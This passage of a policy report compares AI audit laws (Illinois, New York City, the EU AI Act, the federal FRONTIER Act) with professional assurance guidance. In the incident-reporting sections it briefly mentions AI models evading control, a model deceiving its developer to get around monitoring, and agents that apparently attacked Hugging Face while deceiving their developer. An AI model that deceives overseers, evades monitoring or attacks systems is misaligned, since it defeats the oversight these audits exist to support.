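Bank supervisors expect banks to monitor their models, but generally let each bank decide whether to hire an outside auditor. Most AI laws for other industries similarly have companies check their own systems and either publish the results or keep them for officials. However, Illinois requires outside audits for developers of the most capable models, and New York City requires them for employers that screen job applicants with software.

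### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois legislators passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI models (DLA Piper, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits only of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The bank in the earlier example has no duties under the act because it uses someone else's model. A well-funded laboratory that trains a frontier model but has revenue below that threshold must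 publish some information about the model but doesn't need an audit.

From 1 January 2028, each large frontier developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how the developer manages catastrophic risks. The act defines these as foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases in which the model does this by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the security of model weights and the risks from models that the developer uses only internally.

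The audit duty starts on the same date, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later.

| Question | Illinois's rule |
|---|---|
| Who may do the audit? | A third party with demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier safety; neither side may have a financial interest in the other |
| Who pays? | The company, but payment may not depend on the result |
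| What can the auditor see? | "All materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents; the company may insist on reading at its offices and forbid copies |
| What must the report contain? | Whether the company substantially complied; any material deviations and the reasons for them; recommendations; a detailed assessment of internal controls; the audit team's names, conflicts of interest and methods; the lead auditor's signature |
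| Who sees it? | Within 30 days of receiving it, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general |
| What is the penalty? | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |

Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. A company can incur one by failing to have an audit, failing to publish a required document, or violating its own framework.

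### Where the Illinois audit is weak

The act requires the auditor to check whether the company kept its promises, but not to judge whether those promises were adequate. For example, if a developer's framework says it will ask each new model 50 questions about biological weapons, the auditor can confirm that the developer asked all 50 without assessing whether they could reveal a dangerous ability. A company that promises little will therefore find it easier to pass. The assessment of internal controls gives the auditor more discretion, because it must cover whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority.

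The statute also limits the audit to compliance with Section 10, which contains the framework and the rules on publication. The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are in Section 15 and the protections for whistleblowers are in Section 20, so an auditor could follow the statute exactly without checking whether the company had reported every incident on time. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with "the Act's obligations".

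Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but no detailed standards for frontier AI are generally accepted. The act also doesn't specify whether audits must provide limited or reasonable assurance. Two auditors could therefore do very different amounts of work and both report that a company had "substantially complied". Levi and colleagues suggest that developers hold a trial audit before 2028, which would also let auditors work out what "substantially complied" means.

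A company must hire an auditor each year, but the act sets no date by which the auditor must finish. The 30-day deadline for publication starts only when the company receives the report, so the first reports could appear as late as 2029. The company does not have to respond to the auditor's recommendations, whereas a platform audited under the EU's Digital Services Act must respond within a month. The company still has a reason to fix the problems an auditor finds, since breaking its own framework is a violation and the attorney general could use the published report to find the evidence.

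Officials may see little more of the report than the public does. The company may redact trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it must describe and justify each redaction. When the agency or the attorney general asks for the report, the act provides for access "with redactions". Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, the European Commission receives the full text.

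The penalties are small for companies of this size. One million dollars is 0.2% of the revenue of a company just above the threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. It is also roughly the lowest price that Brundage and colleagues estimated for a moderately deep audit, so a company would save little or nothing by paying the fine instead. Most companies will probably comply, because customers and investors would notice a missing audit. Hiring an undemanding auditor is an easier way to avoid embarrassment than skipping the audit.

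### What Illinois requires between audits

Large frontier developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They must give staff an anonymous way to report dangers. The bill that both houses of the Illinois General Assembly passed requires companies to share the staff reports and the companies' responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except that an officer or director whom a report accuses of wrongdoing doesn't receive it. This gives the board information that doesn't depend on executives' accounts.

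All frontier developers, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the definition is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

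The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face might not have had to be reported. Nobody has reported that it injured anyone, so the duty would probably have depended on how far the agents deceived OpenAI and what their deception showed about catastrophic risk. A company could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report, and the yearly auditor would not have to check that decision.

### California and New York

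California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended in 2026, share most of Illinois's rules. All three states require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, describe new models and report serious incidents.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
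| Revenue threshold for the fullest duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's audit requirement as having "no analog" in the other two states. California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but does not require developers to use them. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits starting in 2030. SB 1047, a broader California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required them starting in 2026.

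Disclosure requirements can have some effect without an audit. A company that publishes a framework and then ignores it risks a penalty in California too, and an employee who notices can report it. But outsiders can rarely tell whether a company followed its framework, because the evidence is inside the company. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls the Illinois law a step from transparency to verification. Verification matters most for controls that outsiders cannot observe, such as the security of model weights.

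Lawyers disagree on how much trouble three state laws cause for developers. Levi and colleagues call them part of an "emerging patchwork". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that they are so similar that they have created a de facto national standard. The second description seems more accurate for frontier safety, because a developer can write one framework for all three states, use the 72-hour deadline everywhere and publish one audit report.

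### The European Union's AI Act

The EU regulates a wider range of ordinary systems. Its AI Act imposes the heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, which include tools for screening job applicants, most models used to assess people's creditworthiness, and AI safety components in regulated products such as lifts. A customer-service assistant like the bank's is not normally high-risk. The act calls the developer of a system its "provider", so a bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both provider and deployer.

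The duties for most high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

| Article | Who does the work | What they must do | When | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17, quality management | Provider | Keep written procedures for testing, data, monitoring and incidents, and set out the responsibilities of management and staff | Throughout | Authorities on request |
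| 43, conformity assessment | Usually the provider | Check that the system and the quality procedures meet the act's requirements | Before release and after any substantial modification | Authorities on request; the provider signs a declaration |
| 72, post-market monitoring | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs, following a written plan | Throughout the system's life | Authorities on request |
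| 26, deployers' duties | Deployer | Use the system as instructed, monitor it, assign trained people to oversee it, and generally keep its logs for at least six months | Throughout use | Provider and authorities, if a risk or serious incident appears |

A conformity assessment is usually a self-assessment. The provider of a hiring tool or credit model checks its own work and signs the declaration. An outside "notified body" must take part only in some cases, such as when the provider of a biometric system (for example, remote face recognition) has not fully applied the EU's recognised standards, or when a product already needs outside approval under its own safety law. An employer that buys a hiring tool with a European conformity mark is therefore relying on the vendor's own assessment of the tool.

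National authorities can demand the records behind that assessment and fine a company that breaks these duties up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the lower figure applies. A vendor with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million. These fines give vendors a strong reason to assess themselves carefully, provided the authorities inspect often enough to catch those that don't.

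Article 17 requires a provider to have a written "accountability framework" that covers managers and other staff. The framework need not name a director or make one personally liable, whereas British regulators can hold a bank's senior managers personally liable. Banks can meet most of Article 17 by following the governance rules in financial services law, but they must still manage risks, monitor systems after they go on the market and report serious incidents as the act requires.

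A deployer monitors an AI system according to the provider's instructions, and the provider's own monitoring relies partly on what deployers report. Suppose the vendor of a hiring tool tells employers only to "review results regularly". Each employer might look at a monthly total and see nothing wrong, while the vendor hears of no problems and assumes there are none. An employer would do better to ask the vendor for specific measures and limits before buying.

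The six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for a yearly audit, so a deployer that wants one should keep its logs longer, as far as privacy law allows.

### Outside evaluation of general-purpose models in Europe

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which took effect on 2 August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, one tenth of the American states' threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

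The act doesn't require the provider to hire outsiders for this. But companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, commit to having qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. A company may skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be acceptably safe, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

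Because so few qualified evaluators are available, a company might use the second exception often. The results go to the Commission's AI Office as part of a report on the model, and the public may see only a summary. This testing does not audit whether the company follows its own framework.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign must show another way that it meets the act's requirements. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. That power may be more useful than the code, because the company doesn't choose the evaluator.

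### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City has more experience with compulsory AI audits than any of these governments, and much of it is discouraging. Its Local Law 144, enforced since 5 July 2023, covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to help choose whom to hire or promote in the city. An independent auditor must have checked the tool for bias within the previous year. The employer must publish a summary of the results, including impact ratios for sex and race or ethnicity, and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

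Under Local Law 144, the auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The law sets no minimum score, so an employer whose tool selects women at half the rate of men can comply by publishing that figure, although the employer might still be breaking discrimination law.

The city's rules let many employers decide that they are not covered. The rules apply to a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. An employer can say that its recruiters look at the score alongside the CV and treat neither as more important. Outsiders can't easily check this, because they don't see how recruiters make decisions.

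*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports a search of 391 employers' websites by 155 student investigators. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or 4.6%, and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law. Some may not have used automated hiring tools, some may have decided that the rules didn't apply to their tools, and others may have ignored the law. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell which explanation is correct, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

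The city department responsible for enforcement has not found out either, according to *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a review published by the Office of the New York State Comptroller in December 2025. The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two about these tools between July 2023 and June 2025. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's complaint line, operators misdirected 75% of them. The department also reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

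Complaints are a poor way to enforce a law like this because an applicant who never received a notice may not know that software scored the application, let alone that nobody had audited the software.

Higher fines might not have helped much, because the existing fines would already be a serious sum for many employers if they expected to pay them. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use is a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool on 250 days could therefore owe as much as $374,000.

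Illinois avoids some of these problems. Revenue is easier to verify than the weight a recruiter gives to a score, and probably no more than about a dozen companies will qualify. From January 2027 the state will also publish a list of large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, so a listed company with no audit report will be easy to spot. New York City could do something similar by making every large employer sign a statement saying whether it uses a hiring tool. The city could then check the statements of employers that claimed to be exempt.

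Like New York City, Illinois lets the company choose the auditor and sets no standard for the results. The attorney general will also need staff who can judge whether an auditor did the work properly. Otherwise, the state may repeat the city's mistake of leaving the checks to people who can't detect violations.

### The FRONTIER Act

Federal law requires no general audit of AI systems. The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It replaced their broader June draft, the Great American AI Act, which also covered AI literacy and the workforce, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

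The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers of frontier models into three tiers. It measures money over the previous three years.

| Tier | Threshold | What someone must check | Who does it, and how often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained a frontier model | The new model's risks, in a published report | The developer, at each release |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Whether the developer followed its own framework | An outside auditor it chooses, every year |
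| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | A federally licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

The bill's yearly audit requirement for large developers copies much of Illinois's wording but fixes several of its weaknesses. Because the threshold includes spending, the bill would cover a lab that invests heavily but has few sales. Auditors would have access to personnel and systems as well as documents. The Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would limit how little a company could promise. The department would also receive unredacted copies of the documents that companies redact before publishing.

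Penalties could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation, so a developer that went 90 days without a required audit could owe $90 million. The bill would also require developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if it injured no one.

Licensed verifiers would assess whether the safeguards are good enough, which Illinois does not require. They would send each report to the government and the company at the same time, making it harder for the company to soften the wording first. If a verifier found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Secretary could then restrict the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for a renewable 90-day period after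 a full written finding.

A verifier could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. It could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and that the company had failed to make the recommended repair. This gives verifiers a good reason to report faults, but also a reason to list every conceivable fault, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

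Verifiers would apply a vague standard, under which safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. One verifier might give great weight to possible medical discoveries and another to a small chance of a pandemic, so both could examine the same evidence competently and disagree. The standard is therefore a poor audit criterion unless the department's regulations define it more precisely.

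Nat Purser of AVERI, the institute that Brundage founded to promote frontier audits, called the bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. Purser had criticised the June draft and still wanted improvements.

Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's referral to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that 11 other AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

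### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a rival proposal that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

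The difference over blocking models could matter a great deal in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary restrict a model first and the developer challenge the order afterwards, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the government to persuade a judge first, perhaps while the model remained in use. Anthropic's approach offers more protection against a Secretary who acts on weak evidence or for political reasons. The FRONTIER Act also guards against this with time limits, a quick hearing and court review, which seems a better balance when the danger is imminent.

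If evaluators didn't need licenses, more of them could start work soon, but companies could choose lenient ones and no official could remove an evaluator for poor work.

### Should federal law override the states?

Both proposals would override some state laws. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden them for three years, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act would override less, but it would bar states from imposing new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on AI developers for catastrophic risks from frontier models. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. States could still protect children and regulate companies that deploy AI, so Local Law 144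 would presumably survive.

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the consumer group Public Knowledge objected to the earlier draft but supports the narrower wording. Anthropic's draft has been less successful on this point. The company admitted that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Supporters of a national rule want to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). One competent federal office could also build more expertise than 50 states working separately. Pritzker gave the opposing argument when he signed the Illinois act, saying that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had "so far been unwilling", according to Capitol News Illinois. States would give up existing laws for one that a later administration might not enforce.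 The FRONTIER Act reduces this risk by letting state attorneys general sue under the federal law.

The argument that state laws create a patchwork is fairly weak while the three laws are so similar, but it would become stronger if other states wrote different audit rules. Illinois's law already lets a developer comply with a federal law instead if the state agency finds it equivalent. One condition is that the federal law requires independent audits at least as strict as those in Illinois. Congress could reasonably apply the same test before overriding the states.

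Congress should also avoid a gap between state and federal audits, which it could do by leaving the state audit duties in force until the federal ones begin. The FRONTIER Act gives large developers a year after enactment to hire their first auditor. If Congress passed it in June 2028 and overrode the Illinois law immediately, a developer that had not finished its first state audit could abandon it and wait until June 2029 to hire another auditor.

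## Professional guidance on continuous assurance compared with the law

Most AI laws leave companies to decide how to check a system from week to week. Professional bodies give far more detail, but a company can usually ignore their guidance without being fined. Some of the guidance does have legal force, though, and a company that follows the guidance can still break the law.

### Who wrote the guidance, and for whom

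Two of the main documents, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) and the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, are for any organisation that builds or uses AI. The IIA's *Framework de Auditoria de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), the Portuguese edition of its AI auditing framework, is for internal auditors. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, has added AI to its general auditing standards, ITAF. The newest of the five, COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), is for the managers who run controls as well as the people who check them.

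| Document | Issuer | Main readers | Current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, the US government's standards agency | Organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI | January 2023; revision in progress |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | December 2023 |
| AI auditing framework | The Institute of Internal Auditors | Internal auditors, their heads and audit committees | September 2024 |
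| ITAF | ISACA | IT auditors | Fifth edition, the first since 2020 |
| Guidance on generative AI | COSO, a group of five American accounting and auditing bodies | Managers, boards, internal and external auditors | February 2026 |

NIST's framework is voluntary and divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The bank in the earlier example would govern its assistant by deciding who is responsible for it, and map its risks by listing what the assistant can see and do. It would then measure how often the assistant reveals a balance too early, and manage the problem by deciding what to fix first.

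The revision of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is partly political. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Removing them doesn't change discrimination law, so a company with a hiring tool should keep testing it for bias whatever the new text contains.

ISO/IEC 42001 is the only one of the five that leads to a certificate for a company. To get one, the company must follow the standard's main clauses, as IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* (2024) explains. These cover subjects such as leadership, risk assessment, monitoring, internal audit, review by senior managers and the correction of faults. TÜV NORD's *ISO 42001 requirements explained* points out that the standard concerns how an organisation manages AI, and doesn't specify how to design an individual system. (TÜV NORD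 is a certifier.)

COSO's paper applies the organization's more influential 2013 framework for internal control to generative AI. According to KPMG's *COSO releases Gen AI roadmap* (2026), the 2013 framework sets authoritative expectations, while papers like the new one help companies apply it.

### What the guidance asks a company to do

The five documents largely agree that a company should know which AI systems it has, give each one an owner, keep checking it and tell the board about serious problems. COSO gives the most specific guidance on daily work. It asks companies to treat an AI system's output as a claim that needs evidence, and its instructions as settings that nobody can change without approval. Under this guidance, the bank's marketing staff could not have added June's paragraph about savings accounts until someone had approved it and recorded how to undo it.

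COSO also asks a company to reassess the risks of a significant change, including one made by a supplier, before it affects operations. It recommends combining continuous monitoring with separate evaluations, such as simulated attacks, because a slow decline in accuracy can be hard to notice day by day.

One of COSO's illustrations shows why the interval between checks matters. A legal team uses AI to find termination clauses in contracts. The AI is highly accurate on clean documents but much less so on scanned faxes, so the team sends doubtful faxes to a person. Later, during quarterly monitoring, the team finds that a supplier's update to the text-recognition software has made the results worse. It reverses the update within 24 hours, but the fault could have existed for almost three months before anyone looked. Testing the update first, as COSO recommends elsewhere, might have prevented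 the problem.

The IIA suggests a simpler way for auditors to start, by asking around the company how people are using AI. Many organisations have no central record of this use, so auditors may need to help managers create one. The IIA also has a procedure for systems that nobody can fully explain. For example, if the vendor of a hiring tool won't describe its training data, the auditor should record the gap as a risk, update the board if biased results appear, and advise on a remedy, such as moving to a more open vendor.

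ISACA's new edition of its audit framework, ITAF 5, encourages automated checks and recurring analysis between audits. Carmichael (2026), who led the work on the new edition, adds in *Why ITAF 5 Matters* that auditors can now often test every transaction instead of a small sample. This removes sampling error, but only for the records a company has kept.

### Where guidance is stricter, and where the law is

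The law is stricter than professional guidance about punishing failure and mostly stricter about disclosing results. Guidance is mostly stricter about how a company checks its systems, but only partly stricter about how often. The law is generally no stricter than guidance about naming who is responsible, though one might expect it to be.

| Question | Guidance | Law | Usually stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
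| Who answers for the system? | A named owner for each AI tool, and executives who answer for risk | Usually the company; a named senior manager at British banks | Guidance |
| How independent is the checker? | Staff who did not build the system, internal auditors or an outside certifier | An outside auditor in Illinois and New York City; usually the provider itself under the EU's AI Act | Varies |
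| How often do checks happen? | Continuously, with further reviews at intervals the company chooses | Every year in Illinois and New York City; throughout the system's life under the AI Act | Guidance on frequency, law on fixed dates |
| What method must they use? | Detailed controls, but few set calculations | Impact ratios in New York City; little detail in Illinois | Guidance |
| What evidence must the company keep? | Instructions, outputs, versions, approvals and repairs, in proportion to the risk | Under the AI Act, logs for at least six months and technical documents for ten years | Guidance on content, law on duration |
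| Who sees the result? | Managers, directors and auditors; customers may see a certificate | The public in Illinois and New York City; officials on request under the AI Act | Law |
| What follows from failure? | A repair, and perhaps the loss of a certificate or professional credential | Fines and court orders | Law |

COSO recommends that every generative AI tool have a named owner with the authority to change it and accountability for what it does. Most AI laws impose duties on the company and let it decide who carries them out. The main exception is the British rules for senior bank managers. Regulators can fine a person named under those rules, whereas an owner named under COSO's guidance who neglects a system answers only to their employer.

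ISO/IEC 42001 certification can require more independence than the AI Act does. A vendor of hiring tools may assess its own product under the Act, but certification requires an outside body that has not sold the company advice on its AI management system. However, that body examines how the company manages AI and may look at the hiring tool only briefly.

The IIA suggests that internal auditors join the team of executives and specialists that leads a company's AI projects, as long as the arrangement protects their independence. This carries some risk, so a company that does it should have a different auditor check those projects.

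Professional guidance recommends more frequent checks than most laws require, but it rarely sets a fixed interval. NIST lets each organisation decide how often to review its risks. ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal audits "at planned intervals", so a company that planned one a year could satisfy the standard, although its certifier would also visit at least once in most calendar years. The IIA wants companies to consider continuous testing, depending on how they use AI. AIUC-1 is unusual among private standards in requiring quarterly retests. New York City's yearly deadline is less demanding than continuous monitoring, but it is much easier to tell when an employer has missed it.

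There are two exceptions on method, where the law is stricter than professional guidance. No professional document prescribes a calculation as exact as New York City's impact ratio. The EU's rules for auditing online platforms also require reasonable assurance, whereas the IIA's framework says internal auditors will probably be able to give only limited assurance about AI. The IIA (2024) is not entirely consistent, because its web page introducing the framework says it "emphasizes reasonable assurance". The framework's more cautious position seems the safer guide for a board, at least for complex systems.

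COSO's most useful rule on evidence bases how much a company should keep on whether managers rely on the AI. Suppose software matches accounting entries to invoices. If a manager approves the matches using only the software's output, the company is relying on the AI and should keep the instructions, settings and model version, explain how it chose any sample, and show how it resolved exceptions. If someone repeats the matching on a sample and records the result, the company can keep less evidence about the AI. The same distinction would work well for hiring, where an employer needs much better records if recruiters simply accept a tool's scores than if they read every application themselves.

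COSO's guidance covers disclosure, asking companies to communicate clearly with customers, investors and others whom generative AI materially affects. But each company decides what counts as material, and few would probably volunteer a poor impact ratio.

Professional bodies can also punish failure in a limited way. Under ISO (2025), certifiers can suspend or withdraw an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or reduce its scope. Auditors who hold ISACA's CISA credential must follow ITAF, according to ISACA's *ITAF updates reflect evolving emerging technology landscape*, so they risk losing the credential if they don't. These penalties can matter more than a small fine, because a vendor whose largest customers insist on a certificate might lose millions in sales without it.

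### How guidance gains legal force

Guidance can become part of the law in several ways. In the EU, the European Commission can ask the European standards bodies to write a standard that supports a particular law. If the Commission then cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard. Authorities must presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers, unless they can show otherwise. This is called a presumption of conformity. A company can use another method, but must then show that it works.

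ISO/IEC 42001 has become a European standard, and Slovenia's standards body, SIST (2026), has published its own edition. A European standard creates a presumption of conformity with the AI Act only if it is cited in the Official Journal. ISO/IEC 42001 also fits the act poorly, because it lets a company choose many of its own objectives, whereas Article 17 requires procedures to ensure that each high-risk system complies with the act. The European standards bodies therefore began work on a separate standard for Article 17, EN 18286. A vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may not be enough to satisfy a European regulator.

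American states have tried statutory defences. The Texas law on AI, in force since 1 January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through adversarial testing, among other ways. Discovery through an internal review also counts, but only if the company substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI (a companion to the main framework) or another recognised framework. A company that adopts NIST's framework but never looks for violations doesn't qualify for this defence. The law refers to the latest version of NIST's profile, so federal officials could change what a company must do to qualify by revising a voluntary document.

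Colorado's 2024 AI act contained a similar defence, which named both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001. To use it, a company had to follow one of them and also find and cure the violation. Colorado changed its law in 2026, so older accounts of this defence may be out of date.

The Transparency Coalition reports that state lawmakers are using NIST's voluntary standards as a baseline for new laws. It calls NIST's framework the only generally recognised one for AI risk, but that claim overlooks ISO/IEC 42001.

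COSO's 2013 framework has long had legal weight. Managers of companies listed in the United States must assess their controls over financial reporting every year against a recognised framework, and the Securities and Exchange Commission accepts COSO's. The chief executive and chief financial officer must also personally certify the company's financial reports. If the company uses AI to match invoices, they need to know whether that control works. Guidance on AI can therefore affect these executives indirectly, but only where it concerns financial reporting, so a chatbot that leaks account balances would usually fall outside these requirements.

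A contract can make almost any guidance binding. A bank could require the developer of a model it uses to keep its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and could terminate the contract or claim damages if the developer lost it. The IIA recommends that contracts with AI suppliers include a right to audit. Public promises can have a similar effect, because a company that falsely advertises that it follows NIST's framework may be engaging in deception under consumer law.

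Finally, courts may use guidance as evidence of what a careful company would have done. An employer that followed COSO's paper could cite it in its defence, and a rejected applicant could cite the same paper against an employer that ignored it. Following common practice doesn't guarantee a successful defence. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about. Few tugboat owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could reason the same way about a company that monitors its AI no better than its competitors do.

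### A certified company with unmet legal duties

Suppose a retailer buys a hiring tool from a vendor, uses it in New York City and the EU, and interviews only applicants there who score above 70. The retailer has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and pays a testing firm to retest the tool every quarter. The firm sends the tool 2,000 invented applications and checks that it scores them consistently and resists manipulation.

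| Legal duty | What the retailer has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| New York City: a bias audit by an independent auditor within the past year | Four retests a year | Impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of them |
| New York City: publish a summary | A certificate on its website | The ratios and the date of the audit |
| New York City: tell candidates at least ten business days before using the tool | An internal policy on transparency | The notice |
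| EU data protection law: safeguards for decisions made without meaningful human involvement | A named owner for the tool | A legal basis for such decisions, and a way for applicants to have a person reconsider them |
| EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027: human oversight, monitoring and logs | Most of this, if its procedures work | Possibly staff trained on this tool, and logs kept for six months |
| EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027: tell applicants and workers about the tool | An internal policy on transparency | The notices |

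The retailer is already breaking New York City's law, however good its retests are. The bias audit usually can't rely on invented applications, because the city's rules require data from real use unless there is too little of it for a statistically significant result. The retailer could fix this cheaply by giving the testing firm its records of real applicants once a year and asking it to calculate the ratios, provided the firm meets the city's standard for independence.

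European data protection rules already apply to hiring tools, well before the AI Act's duties for them take effect. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a hiring score that determines who gets an interview, even if a recruiter formally approves the list.

The certificate should have helped the retailer notice these gaps, since ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to understand the outside issues and expectations that affect its use of AI. A good certifier would ask for a list of the laws that apply to each system. But the certifier checks whether the retailer has a sound process for finding those laws, and doesn't certify that the retailer complies with every one. The certificate might not cover the hiring department, so a reader should check its scope.

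### A company that meets the law and fails the guidance

Suppose a warehouse company uses a similar tool only in New York City. It gives candidates the required notice. Each January, an independent auditor calculates the previous year's impact ratios, and the company publishes them. Nobody at the company is responsible for the tool or checks its results during the rest of the year.

From January to September, the tool selects 50% of men and 46% of women, a ratio of 0.92. At the start of October the vendor updates the model. The tool still selects 50% of men, but only 35% of women, so the ratio falls to 0.70. If the number of applicants is the same every month, the tool selects

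> 0.75 × 46% + 0.25 × 35% = 43.25%

of women over the whole year. The auditor therefore reports a ratio of about 0.87, comfortably above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. The figure is correct, and the company has complied with Local Law 144, but the tool it is using in January is much worse for women than the published result suggests. Women whom the tool rejected might still have a claim under discrimination law.

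The company would not meet most of the guidance. It has no owner for the tool, has no record of which version scored which applicant, and did not test the vendor's update. COSO's guidance would have called for that test before the update took effect. Even simply comparing October's results with September's would probably have exposed the problem by early November, if enough people had applied.

The warehouse company is treating women worse than the retailer is, but only the retailer could be fined under Local Law 144. This is more a weakness in the law than an excuse for the retailer, whose applicants still have no published figures. New York City could partly fix the law by requiring a new audit after any substantial update and asking auditors to report each quarter's ratio as well as the yearly one.

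### Do certificates reward paperwork?

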